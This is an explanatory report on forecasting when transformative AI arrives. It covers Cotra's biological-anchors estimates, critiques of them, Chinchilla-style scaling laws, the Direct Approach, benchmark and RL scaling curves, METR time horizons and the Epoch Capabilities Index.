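Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra looked at training instead. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) model with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

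The lifetime anchor is the simplest. It equates training a model with a child growing into a productive adult:

- Brain speed: 10^15 FLOP/s
- Time from birth to peak productivity, about 32 years: 10^9 seconds
- Total: 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

Cotra did not think 10^24 FLOP would be enough, so she put the median a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, though she called the multiplier somewhat arbitrary. She had three reasons for going higher. Existing models learned from far more data than a person does. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, or about 100 lifetimes of reading. Babies may also start with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. Finally, human technology usually costs far more to make than its natural counterpart.

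She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and partly discounted the range from there to 10^27. She reasoned that companies could already afford runs near the bottom of that range, and would probably have done one if it would produce a transformative model. This raised the lifetime anchor's median to 10^28.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
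|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, seconds to minutes per training example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, minutes to days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
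| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, hours to decades per example | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The three neural-network anchors have most of the weight. Cotra supposed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, ten times her estimate for the brain, and would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the brain's number of synapses. Larger models need more training examples, and she took the number to grow with the parameter count raised to the power of about 0.8. The training compute is then:

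FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Ajeya Cotra's largest uncertainty was the length of a training example, which she called the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets this feedback after every word, while one that learns to run a company might get it only after years. At the short-horizon median of 32 seconds, each example takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, so a total of 10^31 FLOP implies about 3 × 10^13 examples. If each example lasted a year, the same number of examples would take about a million times as much compute.

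The genome anchor keeps the long examples but has far fewer parameters, about 7.5 × 10^8, on the idea that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra doubted it because a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. By the same arithmetic, researchers should also have been able to spend about $2 million to train a model that learned new games as quickly as a person, but nobody had done so.

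To estimate the compute used by evolution, she multiplied the 10^21 tiny worm-like ancestors alive at any time by 10^4 FLOP/s each, which gives 10^25 FLOP/s. She then multiplied that by the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, for a total of 10^41 FLOP.

### From a requirement to a date

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap between these requirements and what a developer could afford. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. A simplified calculation for the genome anchor, for which she assumed three years, shows how they combine:

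- Affordable in 2025: $10^9 × 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10^26 FLOP
- Gap: 3 × 10^33 ÷ 4 × 10^26 = 7.5 million, or about 23 doublings
- Doublings per year: 0.5 from spending + 0.4 from prices + 0.33 from methods = 1.23
- Time to close the gap: 23 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 19 years, or about 2044

According to Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report, the calculation across all the anchors gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050. She moved it to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) because AI had progressed surprisingly fast, training on short examples looked more promising, and she had adopted a less demanding definition of "transformative".

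### Adding gradual automation

Cotra's calculation uses a single compute threshold. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept a compute requirement for full automation but modeled AI taking over tasks gradually before that point. His model includes an "effective FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to automate all cognitive tasks and that needed for the easiest 20%. If full automation took 10^36 FLOP and the gap were 10,000, AI could do the easiest 20% at 10^32.

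This changes the forecast because partial automation speeds up further progress. AI that can do some jobs attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI that can do some research improves chips and methods. The compute still required therefore falls while the compute available rises. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the approach, reports that accounting for this feedback moves the median date from 2053 to 2043.

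Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, builds the same idea into a model of the whole economy. Effective compute determines the share of tasks that AI can do, automation raises output, and some of the output pays for more chips. The compute needed for full automation is again an input, which can be estimated from the brain anchors or by another method, such as Epoch's Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a review hosted by Epoch AI that he disagreed substantially with GATE's modelling choices, possibly because he held different views about the facts.

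Both models take the compute requirement as given and show how an economy might approach it, so they add no new evidence about the requirement itself. Any error in it carries through to the projected date. The gap is still useful for thinking about thresholds, because AI could automate much of a developer's research with a small fraction of the compute needed to automate every job.

### Does biology constrain a machine at all?

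Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation evolution or a brain performs is not a reliable guide to how much a differently designed machine would need. A brain also runs on 20 watts, he argued, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts.

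He also doubted that more compute could make up for missing ideas. One of his challenges, included in *Bio Anchors*, a digest of Alexander's earlier writing on the dispute, was to play professional-level Go using only the technology of 2006 but 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016. That multiple is roughly a decade of progress at the rate Cotra assumed. In 2006 researchers had barely begun to learn how to train deep networks, so a team with ample compute would not have known how to use it.

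Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this critique addressed assumptions about how transformative AI would be developed that Cotra's report explicitly did not make. He titled another essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The bound comes from considering a brute-force route, which is to train one enormous model by known methods. If that would work with a given amount of compute, transformative AI should arrive no later than when that amount becomes affordable, and a cleverer route would only bring the date forward.

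This is a fair defence of the upper end of the distribution, although that bound isn't firm. The evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment, which anyone re-running evolution would also have to simulate. The defence doesn't support the lower end, which is the part that matters for whether existing chips could already be enough. Cotra based the lower cut-off on what companies had and had not achieved with the methods of 2020, so it has no biological basis and doesn't apply to later methods.

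### How the forecast compares with events

By 2022, training runs had passed the unadjusted lifetime sum of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM, released that year, used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-4 used about twenty times the lifetime sum in 2023. Neither model was transformative, which is evidence against the idea that the methods of the time learned as efficiently as a child. Cotra did not believe that idea either.

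Cotra's adjusted medians are harder to test because the result depends on how quickly methods have improved since 2020. The outside estimates for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, around 10^27 FLOP, are close to her first median for the lifetime anchor and below the revised 10^28. But she stated her requirements in terms of 2020 methods, so the proper comparison is with effective compute. At the rate of progress she expected, six years of better methods would multiply the Mythos estimate by about four, to 5 × 10^27, still below the revised median. If methods instead improved threefold each year, as Epoch's figures suggest, they would multiply it by 3^6, or 729, to about 10^30. That is more than two powers of ten higher, well above the lifetime anchor and a tenth of the short-horizon median.

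According to the retrospectives, the main error was in the same input, the rate at which methods improve. Alexander draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that compounds to a gain of about 140,000-fold instead of about 600-fold. Methods accounted for a factor of about 2.3 in the threefold annual gap, because they improved by 200% a year instead of 30%. The rest came mostly from longer training runs. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation.

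Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her model. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate in her model, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a broad ability that nobody can yet measure. But Alexander cites later research which found that methods at the frontier of AI were improving much faster than methods for matching AlexNet, an easy task with few gains left to find.

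In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated several of Cotra's inputs and did no better overall. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that they expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which developers had already exceeded by 2023. They expected better methods to halve the compute needed for a given result every 1.6 years, which was faster than Cotra assumed, but Epoch's estimate published that December was 0.75 years. Putting their inputs into her model moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090.

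Correcting one rate can move the forecast by about ten years. In the genome example, if better methods cut the compute needed threefold every year instead of halving it every three years, the total rises from 1.23 to about 2.5 doublings a year and the date moves from 2044 to about 2034. The earlier date also requires removing Cotra's thousandfold limit on gains from better methods for that anchor. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had criticised Cotra for entering such rates as fixed values instead of distributions, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

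Alexander takes the corrected result as a sign that the method basically worked, since 2030 fits current expectations. But those expectations could also be wrong, so the agreement is weak evidence for the compute requirement. Data from 2020 to 2025 could test the growth rates. The requirement itself remains untested because nobody has trained a transformative model and compared its compute with the anchors.

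He argues that the lowest neural-network anchor has failed, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and by early 2026 had moved on to tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in one training example, while the tests he cites measure the length of task a finished model can complete. A model could learn from short examples and then carry out long tasks. Either way, he finds that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out.

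### Could a brain-like algorithm need far less?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that training a model corresponds to what a person learns in one lifetime, not to evolution. He therefore multiplies Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed by a billion seconds, without the factor of a thousand that Cotra added. Cotra included that factor partly because current models need much more data than people. Byrnes sees this difference as a reason to think the brain uses a better learning algorithm, which someone might discover and run on ordinary chips.

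The requirement would then be about 10^24 FLOP, or between 10^22 and 10^26 across Carlsmith's range. The central figure is less than a thousandth of the estimate for Mythos and equals the ceiling that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes for all training. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

Brains use far less energy than computers. Byrnes replies to this common objection that the difference hardly matters. A machine that drew 10,000 times as much power as a brain would use 200 kilowatts, and that electricity would cost around $20 an hour, comparable to a person's wage. An H100, including its share of the server and cooling, draws only about 70 times as much power as a brain.

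A more serious problem is that evolution may have given the brain a learning system already tuned to the world, in which case the computation of one lifetime leaves out the search that produced that system. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so whatever evolution supplied must be fairly compact. But a short program can still be very hard to find, and Carlsmith repeatedly warns that the right software may be very hard to create.

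Cotra's economic argument against low requirements has little force against Byrnes's claim, which depends on an algorithm nobody has found. Companies have long been able to afford 10^24 FLOP, but that is evidence only against the methods they knew. Byrnes has no working example, however. The gains since 2020 have come from larger training runs and steady improvements to one family of methods, and Alexander saw no shift to a new paradigm as of early 2026.

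If such an algorithm exists, testing candidates for it might be quick. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in seven hours if the work divided well among them. The work may not divide well, because a child learns in sequence, each experience building on earlier ones. An algorithm that had to learn the same way would gain much less from additional chips, and a single H100 would need about 80 years.

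## What can scaling laws say about a capability no model has yet?

Unlike the brain-based forecasts, which took their compute requirement from biology, scaling laws come from AI models themselves. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that estimates how well a model will predict text from its size and the amount of its training data. Predicting text isn't a dangerous capability, so forecasters need a further step to get from the formula to something like automated research. Some have asked how closely a model would have to imitate human experts, and others have tracked how scores on tests of practical skill rise with compute.

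### The formula

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14% (e^−2).

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls along smooth curves, called power laws, as developers add parameters, data or compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89, whether the starting model was tiny or large. Some of these trends held over more than seven powers of ten.

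Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted one formula for size and data together:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
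- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training.
- A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the data.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so with a fixed budget C, a larger model means fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β, because at that point moving a little compute from size to data, or back, gains nothing. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split:

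- N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β)
- D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, where b = α/(α + β)
- G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β))

The fitted α and β are similar, so a and b are both close to a half. With a hundred times the compute, the model should therefore be about ten times larger and trained on about ten times more data.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with this recommendation to a training setting that the earlier team had kept the same for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. They tested their own formula by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla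 scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions and Gopher 60.0%, which showed that the smooth curves of 2020 described a way of training that wasn't the best one.

The 2022 constants also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them poorly because the fitting software had stopped too early. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, they give 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what Chinchilla used.

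### How long could a model pass for an expert?

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, used the loss to estimate how much text a judge would need to read to tell a model's work from a human expert's. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that a model is at least as competent as the expert if nobody can tell their work apart.

Suppose an ideal judge starts with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote a text, and reads it one token at a time. The judge knows how likely each was to write each token, and multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities. If a human wrote the text, the logarithm of the odds moves towards the right answer by an average of L − E nats per token, where L − E is the model's excess loss, the amount by which it predicts human text worse than a perfect predictor would. If the model wrote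 the text, the average is about the same, provided the model already imitates human text closely.

To be 90% sure, the judge needs odds of nine to one, or ln(9) = 2.2 nats of evidence. One time in ten, the evidence will have led to the wrong answer, so the average net evidence on stopping is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 nats. The average number of tokens is therefore:

tokens needed = slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E)

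The slowdown is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one. Chinchilla's excess loss is about 0.16 nats, so an ideal judge would identify its writing after 11 tokens. The median guess in a poll of Epoch AI's staff was a slowdown of 53, at which a person would need about 600 tokens, or a few paragraphs. If the excess loss halves, either judge needs twice as much text.

Barnett and Besiroglu took scientific papers as their test case, because AI that could do science would probably transform the economy. With Epoch's estimate of the length of a typical paper and the corrected constants, the calculation is:

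- Length the model must sustain: 5,600 tokens
- Equivalent for an ideal judge: 5,600 ÷ 53 ≈ 106 tokens
- Excess loss allowed: 1.76 ÷ 106 ≈ 0.017 nats per token
- Compute-optimal model with that loss: 4.6 × 10^13 parameters and 6.1 × 10^14 tokens
- Training compute: 6 × 4.6 × 10^13 × 6.1 × 10^14 ≈ 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP

This requirement is about 130 times the outside estimate of the compute used for Claude Mythos Preview, and meeting it would take about 40 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1. But the constants describe the methods of 2022. If methods have improved threefold each year since then, the effective compute of Mythos in 2022 terms is 81 times its actual compute, or about 10^29 FLOP, which is close to the requirement.

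The agreement means little because the answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Doubling the length multiplies the compute by about 50. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, using Epoch's ranges for the length and the slowdown.

| Input changed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 × 10^29 |
| Slowdown of 290 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Slowdown of 9.8 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Length of 2,000 tokens | 5 × 10^26 |
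| Length of 222,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10^38 |
| Original 2022 constants | 1.1 × 10^31 |

The smallest figure is less than the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch calls the slowdown perhaps its most subjective input, because it had no reliable data on how quickly trained people can recognise a model's writing. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and rewarding them for identifying its source quickly and accurately. That would narrow the range a good deal, but the formula is also uncertain, since the standard error on E is 0.03 nats, nearly twice the excess loss allowed in the example.

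### Why the result is closer to an upper bound

A model whose work can't be distinguished from a human's must be as competent as the human, but a model can be competent without imitating humans. For example, a Go program can beat every human player with moves no human would choose. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* therefore treats the compute needed for perfect imitation as an upper bound on the compute needed for competence. Developers may find a method that needs less compute, and they seem to have done so in cybersecurity, where Astra's Critical rating did not require its work to look human.

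Epoch allowed for this when it turned the requirement into a forecast. It reduced the gap between each estimate and 10^25 FLOP, measured in powers of ten, to five-sevenths of its size, which would lower the example from 1.7 × 10^29 to about 10^28. It also reduced the probability of requirements near or below 10^25, since models of that size had not transformed the economy. Epoch then combined the adjusted estimates with trends in spending, chips and methods, which gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. It presented these figures as the result of an extrapolation, not as its authors' overall view.

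The authors call the bound soft, and it could fail in several ways. The formula might stop holding long before the example's 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP, about 300,000 times Chinchilla's budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula matches the original runs well when fitted to all of them, but its predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted runs grows. The formula's constants also come from general internet text, not scientific writing.

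The assumption about competence is open to doubt too, because a model could write a convincing paper about an experiment it could never have designed or carried out. Barnett and Besiroglu answer this by allowing the judge any tools and unlimited time to check the results. But a judge who checks them needs much less text to spot a fake, which lowers the slowdown and greatly raises the compute requirement.

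### From compute to benchmark scores

Another way to forecast is to extrapolate test scores directly. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws, which use existing public models and so require no new training runs. From many models' scores on many benchmarks, they found the single combination of scores that best separated strong models from weak ones. This general score accounted for about 80% of the variation in the benchmark scores. Within one family of models, it rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and a model's score on a particular benchmark rises with its general score along an S-shaped curve.

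Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, adapted this idea to the best models available at any time. They compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Each method started from either training compute or release date. Some predicted the benchmark directly, while others first predicted the general score or Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

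| Starting point | Direct to benchmark | Through Elo | Through general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used release dates instead of compute. A release date reflects better methods as well as larger training runs, while a FLOP count reflects only the size of the run. Release dates can therefore help forecast when models will reach a given score, but they can't show how much compute that score requires. The errors also come from short forecasts, some only about two months ahead.

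Pimpale and colleagues then used release date and Elo to forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs, Cybench of security exercises, and RE-Bench of AI research engineering tasks. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches an expert's.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple setup | Forecast for January 2026, best setup | Expected date of strong performance (95% interval) |
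|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is six points below the January forecast for the best setups and far above the forecast for simple ones. The forecasting paper had warned that its forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

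The difference between the two SWE-bench forecasts shows how much a model's score depends on how people use it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in the paper's simple setup and 62% in the best public setup. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so a curve that predicts scores from training compute also needs to specify the setup.

### From scores to danger

Neither loss nor a benchmark score measures harm. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous skill may affect very little of it. If only one token in a million depends on knowing how to grow a particular virus, a model could learn this with almost no change in its loss. Loss can even rise while a model's abilities barely change. In experiments with small models, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) kept training a model on invented facts and found that its average loss rose substantially while its recall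 of the facts stayed near its peak. The median loss tracked performance much better, which suggests that a few very bad predictions had distorted the average.

Broad benchmarks have a similar weakness. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that compute predicts the average score over a large set of tasks but not the score on an individual task. A capability threshold is more like an individual task. The central forecast for Cybench was that agents would reach 90% in December 2026, but by then OpenAI had already rated two models Critical in cybersecurity. Even a perfect forecast of the Cybench score would not have predicted when this would happen, because nobody had established which score corresponded to a Critical rating.

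A scaling law also holds only for the methods and data used to derive it. According to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the best model for Gopher's compute budget has 40 billion parameters when trained on one collection of web text and 73 billion when trained on another. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no fundamental meaning.

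Defenders can partly answer this objection. Kaplan and colleagues found that when a model improves on its training text, it improves by about as much on other kinds of text, so the mix of data may not matter much for general ability. Forecasters can also state a requirement in effective compute and estimate progress in methods separately, as Epoch does. These answers are stronger for broad abilities, such as those needed to automate AI research, than for narrow ones. The compute threshold for a biological weapons capability, for example, could depend on whether a developer included a few specialised documents in the training data.

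### Reinforcement learning follows different curves

All these laws describe pre-training. Progress in reinforcement learning shows up as a success rate, which can't rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount that brings half of the possible gain, and s sets how steeply the curve rises. If s is 2, using three times C_mid brings 90% of the gain. Further compute then adds little and cannot take the model past the ceiling.

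The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. At 40% utilisation, the run would have used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is large for a published experiment but about 1/3,600 of the outside estimate for Mythos.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings than others. A larger model also passed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A forecast from one of these curves therefore applies to one model and one recipe, and a developer who hits a ceiling can change either.

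Later work has found limits to the predictions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the S-shaped curve and a simpler one with no ceiling to two training runs, then continued both runs to nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost identical over the range used for fitting. Beyond that range, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the run that added coding problems levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning, and coding is closer to what the cyber and AI research thresholds involve.

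They also looked at whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new methods or makes it use its existing ones more often. After training on mathematics, the average number of approaches their model used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of its answers took an approach that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. The original model may have been capable of some of those approaches but used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out rare abilities, pre-training still determines much of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

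*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling law holds for every reinforcement-learning environment. One difficulty is that the model learns from its own attempts, so the training data change as the model does. With Khatri and colleagues' method, the model also learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If no model has ever shown a capability, a developer therefore has no success rate to fit a curve to and would have to start with easier tasks or a stronger model.

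## What do the trends of current models imply about the next thresholds?

Models usually reach the top score on a single benchmark too soon for it to forecast a milestone several years away. Forecasters have therefore turned to broader measures on which scores keep rising from one generation of models to the next. They score existing models, work out how the score rises with effective compute, and extend that trend to the score at which they expect the milestone. The effective compute at that score is their estimate of what the milestone requires.

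The most developed example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group argued that trends in existing models had become better evidence about the computing requirement than comparisons with the brain. Its main coding milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading developer would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is lower than replacing a whole research staff, which is one way a model can meet Anthropic's threshold, because people might still have to choose and interpret the experiments.

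### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR hires skilled people to complete most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

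success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

- t is the time a human expert takes.
- h is the 50% time horizon.
- k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) derives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/k), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if k is 1.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people roughly that long, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, not how long GPT-5 worked. Those people were new to the task, and would take longer than someone who already knew the code.

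Horizons vary between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software work, according to a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world was about two minutes. This variation matters less for forecasting an Automated Coder, whose work resembles METR's tasks, than for forecasting a threshold that involves laboratory work.

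From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The pace has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put it at one doubling every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. METR is now struggling to measure further progress. It added longer tasks in January 2026 but acknowledged that the new set still had relatively few that could challenge the latest models (METR, 2026). Since adding Claude Mythos Preview in May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

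### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this ceiling by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, 41 of them in Epoch AI's current version. Each model gets a capability score C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a:

expected benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits all three at once and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The reasoning test ARC-AGI, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on it, and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72%. Old and new models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

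The index and time horizon largely agree. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon. On the paper's original scale, their formula is:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives about three hours, not far from METR's measurement.

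However, a single score doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from its capability score, while several Claude models did worse than expected on a test with images. A model with unusual cyber or biological skills could therefore cross a threshold at a lower capability score than a more balanced model would.

### Why the index is a straight line in the model

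The AI Futures Project uses the index to express its forecasts. In its August 2026 version, the AI Futures Project treats ECI as a straight-line function of the logarithm of effective compute:

ECI = 161 + 15 × log(E / E_now) / log(g)

Here E is effective compute, and g is the factor by which it grows in a year. E_now is the effective compute of the leading model in August 2026, which had an index score of 161. If g is 10, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points.

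Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had risen at a roughly constant rate over time, even though their method used no information about dates or compute. Effective compute has grown by a roughly constant factor each year, so its logarithm has also risen at a roughly constant rate. Plotting capability against the logarithm of effective compute therefore gives a roughly straight line.

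But any two quantities that rise steadily with time form a line when plotted against each other, whether or not one causes the other. The model bases its line on just two numbers, the current score and its current rate of growth, so the line necessarily fits them. It also assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds as many points at 10^29 FLOP as at 10^25, and that a gain from better methods is interchangeable with one from a larger training run. The project itself calls the idea that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

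### How long a horizon would an Automated Coder need?

The December 2025 model set the requirement by extending the trend in 80% time horizons against effective compute until it reached a guess of the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It used effective compute instead of calendar time because growth in chips and staff may slow, while AI may speed up research.

The result depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much progress as the last. If it does, the trend is exponential. If each doubling takes less than the last, the trend is superexponential and can reach an infinite horizon at a finite level of effective compute. The next table shows the difference for a model that starts with a horizon of one eight-hour working day and first doubles it in four months, assuming effective compute grows steadily.

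| Horizon required (working time) | Doublings | Time if every doubling takes 4 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 4.4 | 18 months | 15 months |
| One year | 8.0 | 32 months | 23 months |
| 100 years | 14.6 | 58 months | 31 months |
| Infinite | No finite number | Never | 40 months |

Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gives about 90% probability to a superexponential trend. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. He also expects a model to need fewer new skills to go from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks than from one minute to five, because planning and correcting mistakes help with all long tasks. He based his estimate of the effect's strength mostly on such intuitions. When the interviewer suggested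 that someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and get an infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027, Lifland replied that the problem was currently unavoidable.

METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. This doesn't rule out a mild superexponential, which looks almost exponential over a few doublings. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project's forecasts with Lifland, calculated in December 2025 that a pure exponential would delay his date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

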